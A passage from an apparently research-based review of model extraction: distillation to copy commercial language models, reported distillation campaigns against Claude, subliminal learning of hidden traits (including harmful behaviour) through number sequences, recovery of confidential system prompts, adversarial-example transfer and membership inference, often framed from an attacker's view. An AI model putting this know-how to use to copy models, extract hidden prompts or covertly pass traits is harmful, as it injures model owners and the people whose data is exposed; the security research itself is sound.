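If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. *Off-policy* distillation uses text written by the teacher. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning is a version of off-policy distillation that uses the teacher's sampled tokens instead of the teacher's full probabilities.

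Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, 2026) varied the source of the training text while keeping the rest of the training fixed. They distilled 8-billion-weight Llama teachers into a 1-billion-weight Llama on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best on-policy students averaged 72% accuracy and the best off-policy ones 73%, but on-policy students scored 10 to 15 points higher on arithmetic puzzles harder than those in training. This could help explain why LoRD did better on some tasks and not others, although LoRD used a different loss and far less data.

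Piskorz and colleagues also tested whether students copy a teacher's incidental habits, by instructing the teacher to reason in Spanish. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish. The exception was the student trained on-policy with *reverse KL*, a loss that penalises the student for writing text the teacher gives a low probability, but not for omitting text the teacher would write. That student began its replies in English, and the teacher probably still gave a high probability to continuing in English. On-policy training can therefore fail to transfer a trait that supervised copying would.

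*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy training has a larger advantage when a weak teacher trains a strong student. In that case, off-policy students scored up to 28.4 points lower than on-policy students, but the gap was less than one point when teacher and student had the same base model. Supervised training on a weak teacher's replies lowered strong students' scores to about the teacher's level. This is a failure for a thief who wants a capable model, but a surrogate that became as weak as its target may well be the more faithful copy.

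These on-policy methods require the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which commercial services generally don't provide. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, avoid this requirement by using rewards from a discriminator, like the one used to imitate game-playing agents. They used 200,000 prompts to train five smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat and compared the results with those of supervised fine-tuning.

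GPT-4o graded the replies and gave the discriminator-trained copies higher scores than the supervised copies on all four test sets. On the main test set, the lead was 1.4 to 1.6 points for three Qwen copies and 0.5 to 0.6 for two Llama copies. The largest discriminator-trained Qwen copy scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 for its supervised counterpart and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself.

Yet the supervised copy resembled GPT-5-Chat more closely in the ways Ye and colleagues measured directly. It shared more short word sequences with the target, and its replies averaged 319 tokens, compared with 329 for the target and 439 for the discriminator-trained copy. Some of the discriminator-trained copy's higher score may reflect a preference for longer replies, although human judges also favoured it. Ye and colleagues regard the shared word sequences as overfitting to local patterns, but such patterns may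 be worth copying for reconnaissance.

### Teachers and students with a similar history

The effect of matching can also be tested by changing the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that students learned little from larger teachers from the same training pipeline, but much more from teachers with additional reinforcement learning. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with two sets of 7,000 maths problems, one that both teachers had solved and one that neither had. The table gives the change in the student's average score on six maths tests for each set.

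| Student | Teacher | Extra reinforcement learning for the teacher | Unsolved problems | Solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Yes | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | No | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | Yes | +13.7 | +13.4 |

Students of same-pipeline teachers already behaved much like their teachers and had little left to learn, so their small gains don't mean that matching prevents copying. For an attacker, the more useful result is that students acquired abilities their teachers had gained through reinforcement learning, even though the students received no reward for correct answers. This happened even on problems the teacher couldn't solve. An attacker with access to the target's probabilities may therefore not need to repeat its reinforcement learning.

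JustRL-1.5B is the R1-Distill-1.5B student after further training, so that pair shared a starting point. Li and colleagues also reversed the roles, with R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher and JustRL-1.5B as the student. JustRL-1.5B lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning, so having had that training did not stop it from copying a teacher without it.

A teacher can still be more useful if its training history is similar to the student's. Li and colleagues gave a pretrained Qwen student two teachers with broadly similar scores. One had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the other was an ordinary chat model. The student initially shared more of its most likely tokens with the first teacher, and it ended with higher scores when trained by that teacher. But its overlap with the second teacher caught up during training, so only the advantage in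 scores lasted.

In *CompassOPD*, Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared teachers from the student's own model family with teachers from another. A Qwen3 student kept improving with a Qwen3 teacher but soon levelled off with one from the later Qwen3.5 family. Using a stronger Qwen3.5 teacher hardly helped, as two that differed by 16.7 points on average produced students that differed by only 0.1.

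This seems to be because much of what a student learns from another family is that family's general habits. On the same student-written text, the signals from the smallest and strongest Qwen3.5 models matched 70% of the time on whether to make a piece of text more or less likely. Gu and colleagues therefore subtracted the small model's signal from the strong one's, which raised students' average scores by 1.8 to 5.5 points. This makes the student a better reasoner, but it may also make it a less faithful copy, because the family habits it removes are part of the target's behaviour.

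A shared family doesn't always help a trait pass from one model to another, either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a hidden preference passed more strongly from a different model than from the student's own base model in 13 of 30 pairs.

### Reported copying of commercial models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of copying its Claude chat models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Fortune (2026) reported these figures as allegations.

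According to Anthropic, the companies wanted particular abilities, such as coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. They collected Claude's replies to train on directly and had it produce tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against set criteria, in effect using it as a reward model.

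A company that has Claude grade its own model's replies can use the grades for reinforcement learning without knowing how Anthropic trained Claude. This is close to the approach that failed in Liang and colleagues' translation test, but it uses written criteria and far more resources. Liang and colleagues also warned that asking a target for such feedback would reveal the attacker's purpose, and Anthropic lists the grading requests among the activity it detected.

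Anthropic does not allege that any of the companies knew Claude's training method or tried to match it, and it does not report how closely their models came to resemble Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax's method did not depend on knowing how a particular target had been trained.

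## Do unrequested traits pass more easily between matched models?

A surrogate can pick up behaviour that the attacker's queries never elicited, and in some experiments it picks up more when it resembles the target. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on an image classifier with a watermark, a set of odd responses that an owner can look for in a suspected copy. They shrank pictures from four CIFAR-10 classes, combined them into collages, and trained the target to put every collage in a class that an ordinary classifier would be very unlikely to choose. They then trained surrogates with five architectures to copy the target, using ordinary CIFAR-10 images as queries.

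| Surrogate | Accuracy | Collages given the owner's response |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-like network (the target's own design) | 83.49% | 83.45% |
| AlexNet | 83.26% | 71.45% |
| VGG16 | 82.08% | 58.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.16% | 51.65% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 42.30% |

The matching copy and the DenseNet-161 copy differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy but by 41 points on the collages. A shared architecture alone can't explain the matching copy's result, because a clean classifier with the target's architecture gave the owner's response to only 0.07% of the collages, even before the researchers picked out the most reliable ones.

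Yang and colleagues conclude that a copy reproduces more of the watermark when its architecture is closer to the target's. But the architectures in the table also get deeper as they get less similar to the target's, from seven layers in the target's own design to 161 in DenseNet-161. Shallow networks may learn this watermark more easily, and an experiment with only one target architecture can't distinguish the two explanations.

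The gap also depended on the query images. The next table shows how often copies gave the owner's response after training on other sets of images.

| Query images | Matching copy | Mismatched copy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 99.65% | 75.00% (VGG16) |
| NICO | 99.75% | 90.90% (ResNet-18) |
| TinyImageNet | 99.85% | 99.70% (DenseNet-161) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.35% | 55.20% (AlexNet) |

With TinyImageNet queries, the DenseNet-161 copy reproduced the watermark almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues suggest that varied pictures teach a copy more of the features that appear in the collages. Their selection of collages probably helped too, because they kept only those that had worked on a trial copy also trained on TinyImageNet.

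Unlike the watermark that copies of Cart-Pole agents failed to reproduce, this one was designed to survive copying. Language models can also pass on traits that nobody designed to spread.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) called this effect *subliminal learning* in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*, published in Nature. In a typical experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They fine-tune a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, leaving out the owl instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

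The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and harmful behaviour passed to students in the same way. It occurred with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, but mainly when teacher and student had the same base model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this. A language model computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, before producing each word. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change the model's behaviour. The instruction to love owls acts roughly like such a vector. It makes the teacher favour owls and also changes which numbers the teacher writes, in ways that have nothing to do with owls. A student with the same base model can fit those numbers by learning a similar vector, which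 makes the student favour owls too.

The vector for owls would shift the choice of numbers differently in another model. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding vectors for ten traits to two models, Qwen and OLMo. A model's own vector generally made it better at predicting text it had written under the matching instruction. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, so training on Qwen's lists would not push a student based on OLMo toward those vectors. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar argument, comparing the teacher to a random network whose outputs only an identical network can trace back to their cause.

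### The theorem on shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the proof. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights during its own training, and let J be the table of how much each returned output changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. When the student takes one gradient step of size ε to reduce this difference, its weights change by

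δ = ε JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ·δ = ε‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student moves at least partly in the direction the teacher moved, whatever the queries were about. If the teacher took one small step towards loving owls, the student's step also brings it closer to loving owls or leaves that preference unchanged.

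When the two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs reflects both what the teacher learned and the difference in starting weights, much as the surrogate's starting weights left an error in the linear example. The guarantee then fails, though this doesn't prove that nothing can pass between the models.

The theorem assumes that the teacher's weights have changed little and that the student takes a single step. The weight change must also affect the teacher's outputs, since JΔ could be zero. Real students take thousands of steps, and the theorem doesn't ensure that the later ones move the student toward the teacher.

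Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied the later training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learned digits through ten outputs, and the network had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. It was never trained on digit images or the teacher's answers to them, yet it classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

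At each step, the researchers compared the direction that would best match the three outputs with the one that would best improve digit recognition. The two overlapped positively on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When the researchers removed the overlapping part of each step, the student matched the three outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. Two students can therefore match a teacher equally well on the outputs they were asked to copy but differ widely on another task.

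Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trace the transfer to the hidden layers that all the outputs share. In the one-step case, they show that the student's digit scores change by

change in scores ∝ M Mᵀ × (the teacher's push towards the correct digit)

where M describes how the extra outputs and the digit scores are linked through those layers. Multiplying by M Mᵀ can weaken the push but can't reverse it. Having few extra outputs limits how much can pass through M. In their experiments, transfer required shared starting weights, and random noise worked better than structured images, which they attribute to noise exciting more of the network.

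This set-up favours the student, because services rarely return meaningless extra outputs. Zhang and Chen also tried a case closer to extraction. They trained a network on both digits and clothing, then made the teacher by further training a copy of it to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and learned to match only the teacher's digit scores on pictures of digits.

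A simulated quantum network picked up the confusion at 95% of the teacher's rate, and a very small network with four hidden units did so at 41%. Wider versions of the small network picked up less, and two small convolutional networks, the usual type for images, picked up almost none. Sharing the target's starting weights may therefore help little when the answers to ordinary queries reveal almost nothing about the hidden behaviour.

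### Varying one shared property at a time

In the theorem, "shared initialisation" means that the teacher and student are fine-tuned from the same base model. For language models, the term can also mean that two base models began pretraining from the same random weights, which is a much weaker match because pretraining changes those weights greatly.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo tested several such matches with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. Teacher models fine-tuned to prefer an animal wrote number sequences, and student models trained on those sequences. Control students trained on numbers written by models without the preference. The researchers had to retrain some Pythia models because versions released as having different starting weights actually had the same ones.

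They repeated this with many training settings and counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did. For those runs, the last column shows how much higher the student's probability was than that of its own matched control.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
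| Pythia: random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: random starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: pretraining data only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

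The medians exclude runs that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain, especially in rows with few successes. Nearly half of all same-model Pythia runs beat every control and gained at least 35.3 points. Only about 7% of runs between Pythia and OLMo beat every control and gained at least 2.5 points.

Even the smallest shares are well above chance, which would rarely produce more than about 6%. Transfer therefore does not require a shared base model, although *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) still describes one as necessary. A shared base model does make transfer far more common and much stronger.

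The weaker matches had less consistent effects. Sharing the random starting weights clearly helped in Pythia but gave no advantage in OLMo, where sharing the pretraining data seemed to help slightly. An attacker who knew the target's random starting weights but didn't have its finished base model might therefore gain little.

The largest cross-model gains in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. An attacker who wanted a working copy would probably stop training earlier and so get less transfer.

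### When the student sees probabilities

The advantage of a shared base model was much less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation, in which the student continued ordinary text with the name of the teacher's preferred animal screened out. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. They also compared Pythia and OLMo models that did or did not share starting weights and pretraining data, and found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs.

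In 13 pairs, a teacher built on a different base model transmitted more than one built on the student's own. In five of those pairs, the teacher built on the different model had the weaker preference for bears.

Models differ in how well they transmit a preference and how readily they acquire one. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Transfer within a matched pair can therefore look weak because the model transmits poorly, much as a poor imitation algorithm can distort a comparison between copied agents.

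Tang and colleagues paired versions of a Pythia model saved at different points in pretraining and gave each version one score as a teacher and another as a student. The product of the teacher's score and the student's score, corrected for how close the two versions were in training, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer through number sequences. Most of the variation therefore came from how good each version was as a teacher or student.

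Probabilities can also reveal the trait directly. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher could still give "bear" an unusually high probability as the next word. To test this, the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, then excluded animal names. Transfer fell sharply. Some remained between a teacher and student with the same base model, but almost none from the smallest Pythia model to the next size up. The part of the signal that doesn't name the trait may therefore still depend on matched models, although this comparison involved few models.

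### The dispute over adapters and optimisers

Researchers also disagree about which training methods produce subliminal learning. Most of the experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights instead.

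Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The best rank depended on the trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before each conversation. One group of students learned under Qwen's default prompt from a wolf-loving teacher's numbers. When tested with that prompt, they mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without it, the figure was 12.9%. A thief who runs a copy under a different prompt from the one used in training might therefore never see the trait.

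Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models of seven or eight billion weights. They argue that the optimiser also matters. Adam, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Plain stochastic gradient descent doesn't, and students trained with it fitted the numbers about as well but didn't acquire the preference. They found that a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and masked the signal for the preference.

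Tang and colleagues nevertheless produced transfer in a Pythia model with 160 million weights using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, though they needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam. The effect therefore doesn't always need adapters or an adaptive optimiser, but their model was far smaller than the ones in which full fine-tuning had failed.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found evidence that many failures to pass on a trait come from how the student is trained. They could recover the teacher's trait from number sequences even when an ordinary student didn't acquire it. When they trained only the student's embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors, the trait appeared in models that had shown no sign of it. Adding meaningless tokens to the system prompt had a similar effect.

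This dispute is about how well a student learns, not whether its learning algorithm matches the teacher's. In most of these experiments, the teacher got its preference from an instruction, so there was no adapter or optimiser to match. The teacher and student shared a base model.

### A trait can pass without being copied faithfully

A student often acquires something related to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular cities, animals and colours and measured how students' probabilities changed for 30 answers in each category. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Each teacher and student shared a base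 model, so mismatched models didn't cause these errors.

A student can also end up with the opposite preference to its teacher's. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had mostly learned that cats were important. With other traits, such as the colour crimson, students were much more likely to name the trait as a favourite if the teacher loved it. For an attacker, an unrequested trait in the surrogate may therefore be a clue to the target's behaviour, but not a reliable copy of it.

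### Copying a product built on an open model

An attacker usually can't download the base model behind a leading commercial chat model, so they can't create the same-model conditions in which traits passed most strongly. But Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 students through OpenAI's service, so someone copying another company's product built on one of those models could start from the same weights without downloading them, although the copy would stay on OpenAI's servers.

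Products built on open models are more exposed. A company might download Qwen, fine-tune it or add a confidential system prompt, and sell access to the result. An attacker who can tell which model the company used can download the same one, so that teacher and student share a base model, as in the experiments.

The attacker might even recover the confidential prompt. Hu and colleagues show that, in theory, the prompt that produced a set of answers fits them better than any other prompt, given enough answers. Their method uses the base model itself to search for that prompt. In tests on number sequences written by Qwen models with four animal preferences, it recovered prompts naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. An earlier method succeeded in seven attempts, and seven other methods never succeeded. The hidden prompts were only a few sentences long and repeated a single preference,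 so a real product's instructions would probably be harder to recover.

Most attackers also want to copy useful abilities, so they ask about many subjects instead of requesting lists of numbers. Hu and colleagues note that traits can pass between different base models when the queries cover many topics. A shared base model may matter less with such queries, just as a shared architecture mattered less in the watermark experiment when the queries came from TinyImageNet.

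## Do later attacks work better from a matched surrogate?

An attacker can use a surrogate to prepare later attacks, inspecting its weights and testing ideas on it without querying the target. An adversarial example *transfers* if it fools the target as well as the surrogate it was made for. A surrogate can also help an attacker work out whether a particular record was in the target's training data, which is called *membership inference*.

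Adversarial example transfer and membership inference both depend on kinds of similarity that fidelity does not always measure. Matching the training recipe has often helped adversarial examples transfer, but in most of the experiments the surrogate was not trained on the target's answers. In membership inference, a mismatched architecture made the attack only slightly less effective when the surrogate was trained to imitate the target.

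### Similar answers and similar gradients

Many attacks make adversarial examples from the surrogate's *input gradient*, which lists how much the surrogate's error would change with each pixel. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, derive what happens when the attacker tries the same change on the target. For a small change of size ε,

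rise in the target's error ≈ ε × ‖g_T‖ × cos(g_S, g_T)

Here g_S and g_T are the input gradients of the surrogate and target, and ‖g_T‖ is the length of g_T. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At a cosine of 0.25, the change raises the target's error a quarter as much as a change based on the target's own gradient would.

Two models can agree perfectly on test inputs and still have different gradients. In the earlier linear example, the target had weights (1, 1) and one surrogate had weights (2, 0). They gave the same answer whenever the two input numbers were equal, so the surrogate would have perfect fidelity on a test that used only such inputs. But the input gradient of a linear model's output is its weight vector, and the cosine between these two vectors is 0.71. For a given size of input change, the one that moves the surrogate's output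 the most would move the target's output only 71% as much as the best change for the target.

### Transfer within and across techniques

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, examined attacks that transfer between models using the same learning technique separately from attacks that transfer across techniques. They used handwritten digits to test neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples).

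To measure transfer within each technique, five models were trained with it, each on a different 10,000 images. Adversarial examples made for one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time. For neural networks the rate was at least 49%, and the other three techniques were more resistant. Sharing the target's technique therefore helps an attack much more with some techniques than with others.

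To test transfer across techniques, they trained five models, one of each kind, on the full training set and tested every model on the examples made for each of the five. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, with success rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on the technique the examples were made for. The neural network was the hardest, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. A neural network surrogate therefore worked better against the decision tree than against a neural network.

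That compares two targets, but an attacker usually has one target and a choice of surrogates. Against the decision tree, examples made with a logistic regression surrogate succeeded 87.42% of the time, so a tree surrogate could have added less than two percentage points. The comparison also put tree surrogates at a disadvantage, because the method for fooling trees changed each image only about a tenth as much as the other methods did.

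Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how the classifiers worked. They trained logistic regression surrogates on the outputs from 800 queries. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the resulting adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. A better-matched surrogate could have raised these rates by at most about 4 percentage points for Amazon and 11 for Google.

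### Architecture families

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) found a larger benefit from matching when it compared families of neural networks. The study used 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five families and made each set of adversarial examples from several members of one family, excluding the target. The table shows the percentage of 100 images that each target family misclassified.

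| Target family | No attack | SqueezeNet surrogates | VGG surrogates | VGG-BatchNorm surrogates | ResNet surrogates | DenseNet surrogates | One surrogate from each family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 38 | 64 | 62 | 50 | 64 | 58 | 70 |
| VGG | 32 | 49 | 96 | 85 | 72 | 63 | 93 |
| VGG-BatchNorm | 28 | 45 | 96 | 95 | 78 | 70 | 93 |
| ResNet | 30 | 39 | 57 | 47 | 87 | 76 | 75 |
| DenseNet | 29 | 35 | 52 | 44 | 77 | 90 | 80 |

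Attacks built on surrogates from the target's own family caused an average error rate of 86%, compared with 61% for surrogates from a single other family. Every family served as both surrogate and target, so the gap can't come from one family making better surrogates.

Matching didn't always give the highest rate. VGG surrogates did as well as VGG-BatchNorm ones against VGG-BatchNorm targets, which is unsurprising because the two designs are closely related. ResNet surrogates tied with SqueezeNet ones against SqueezeNet targets, and a mixture of all five families beat both.

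An attacker who doesn't know the target's family can still use the mixture. It caused an average error rate of 82.2%, compared with the 86.2% that Oh and colleagues report for an attacker who knows the family. Predicting the family from the target's answers first gave 85.7%. Knowing the family therefore raises the error rate by about 25 points compared with using a single surrogate from the wrong family, but by only four compared with using the mixture. However, the mixture always included a network from the target's family, so it was never a complete mismatch.

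These surrogates were ready-made classifiers that were not trained on the targets' answers. The results show that networks from the same family share weaknesses, as independent baselines trained the same way might, but not that a matched surrogate learns more from a target during extraction.

### Agents playing Pong

Chen and colleagues used extracted surrogates to attack agents playing the Atari game Pong, each trained with one of five algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR). They made 1,000 adversarial examples from each surrogate and ran each experiment three times. The attacks succeeded more often when the surrogate had been trained with the same algorithm as the target. They attribute this to the surrogate and target having more similar gradients, but report no measurements of the gradients.

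The matched surrogate might have done better because it had learned from the target's actions, even if the algorithm made no difference. The mismatched surrogates were agents trained from scratch. Separating the two effects would require testing a copy made with a different algorithm and an agent trained from scratch with the target's algorithm. The higher success rate is still evidence that extraction and matching together help an attacker.

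### Learning rates, optimisers and defences

More recent studies suggest that some differences in training matter much more than others. Andreina and colleagues attacked targets made up of three, five or seven networks, each trained on separate data. Varying the networks' architectures, optimisers and learning-rate schedules had little effect on transfer, although the researchers had expected it to reduce transfer by making the networks' gradients less alike. Varying the learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced transfer more.

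This doesn't contradict the results on architecture families, because Andreina and colleagues varied the networks within the target and did not compare one matched surrogate with one mismatched surrogate. One of their main attacks also combined several surrogates, which can make up for not knowing the target's architecture, as the mixture of families did.

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a large effect. They attacked ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10 using ten surrogates with various architectures, all trained at the usual rate of 0.1.

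| Target's learning rate | Accuracy on ordinary images | Share of adversarial examples that failed to fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as the surrogates) | 95% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% |

A tenfold mismatch made almost no difference, while a thousandfold mismatch made nearly half of the examples fail. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the share that failed from 11% to 20% but cut accuracy from 69% to 47%.

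The gradients changed as the formula would predict. The median cosine between the gradients of a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and those of its target was about 0.25 when the target's learning rate was high, and approached 0 when it was low. Zimmer and Karame also argue that low rates protect a target by making it less smooth, meaning that its gradient changes more abruptly between inputs. But a less smooth target raises the upper limit they derive for transfer if everything else stays the same, so in their theory the protection has to come from the less similar gradients.

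The mismatch may not be responsible for the protection. A target trained at 0.0001 might have gradients unlike any other model's, including those of a second network trained at the same rate. Attacking it from surrogates trained at 0.0001 would show whether an attacker who knew the rate could recover the lost success, but the surrogates in the experiments were all trained at 0.1.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) attacked both ordinary and defended image classifiers, testing both kinds of surrogate on each. Defended classifiers are designed to resist adversarial examples, often by training on them. The study covered nine attacks and 181 models.

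Attacks from ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 targets by 49.2 points more than attacks from the best of three defended surrogates. Against defended targets, even the worst defended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than the ordinary ones did. On ImageNet the two gaps were 25.1 and 1.7 points. Each kind of surrogate worked better against its own kind of target, so the difference can't be due to one kind being better overall.

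This is the clearest evidence among the newer studies that a match helps adversarial examples transfer. The surrogate and target have to match in whether they were defended, since the models within each group had many different designs. The benefit is also uneven, because an attacker who wrongly assumes that a target is defended loses far more than one who wrongly assumes that it isn't.

Comparisons between attacks can hide the effect of the surrogate if every attack uses the same one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the choice of surrogate alone could produce high measured transfer rates, and warned that the usual test, with one undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate, can overestimate how well an attack transfers.

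### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference can expose private information. For example, if a model was trained on a clinic's patient records, learning that someone's record was included would reveal that they had been a patient there.

The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, measure this confidence with the score

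log P(correct class) − log P(most likely wrong class)

If a model gives the correct class 90% and the most likely wrong class 5%, the score is 2.9. That score may suggest that a difficult picture was in the training data, but an easy picture could score as high without having been in it. Attackers therefore train *shadow models*, some with a given example and some without it, and check which group's scores the target's score resembles more.

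Ordinary shadow models are trained on the same task as the target, but not on its outputs. They resemble the target only as far as their setup and data match, so a matching architecture is presumably important. Du and colleagues instead train their models to reproduce the target's probabilities, giving most weight to the correct class and the most likely wrong one. The resulting models behave like the target on examples outside the target's training data. Du and colleagues then train these models further on selected examples with the correct labels, to learn how the scores change when an example is added to the training data.

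The next table compares this with two alternatives on CIFAR-10, for an attacker who trains all the models before learning which images to check. The middle column shows the share of training images the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 images that were not used in training. An attacker who guessed at random would identify 0.1%.

| How the attacker trained the models | Training images found | Balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
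|---|---|---|
| Independently of the target | 1.46% | 59.57% |
| By ordinary distillation | 2.46% | 60.08% |
| By the new imitation method | 3.42% | 61.08% |

Imitation more than doubled the number of training images found, although overall accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. It also needed far fewer models, and the full attack took under 7 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with about 6 days for a leading attack that used 256 independent shadow models.

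Du and colleagues then used CIFAR-100 to test surrogates whose architectures differed from the target's. The attack worked best when the architectures matched, but a mismatch reduced its success only slightly. They suggest that imitation makes the models' predictions similar despite their different architectures.

There is a statistical reason to expect this. Before the attacker sees any of the target's answers, a model's score on a given image could vary widely. Let z be that score and o the target's answers to the attacker's queries. Then

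average of Var(z | o) ≤ Var(z)

On average, knowing the target's answers cannot increase uncertainty about the score. An error in the recipe should matter less for an imitating model, which gets much of its information about the target from the answers, than for an independent shadow model, which gets its information from the recipe. The inequality doesn't guarantee that training will use the answers well, but the imitating models' scores fit the target's better than the independent shadow models' scores did on all six datasets tested.

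If this explanation is right, a mismatched architecture should harm independent shadow models more than it harms imitating ones. The architecture test covered only imitating models, so it doesn't show how much imitation compensated for the mismatch. Imitation may also help less with adversarial examples. Membership scores come directly from the probabilities that the surrogate learns to reproduce, but the transfer of adversarial examples depends on gradients, which can differ even when the probabilities agree.

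Other gaps in the attacker's knowledge reduced the attack's success more than the wrong architecture did. When the imitating models learned only from the target's labels, the attack found 2.03% of the CIFAR-10 training images, down from 3.42%. Success also dropped noticeably when the attacker replaced CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes.

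## Can an attacker find out how the target was trained?

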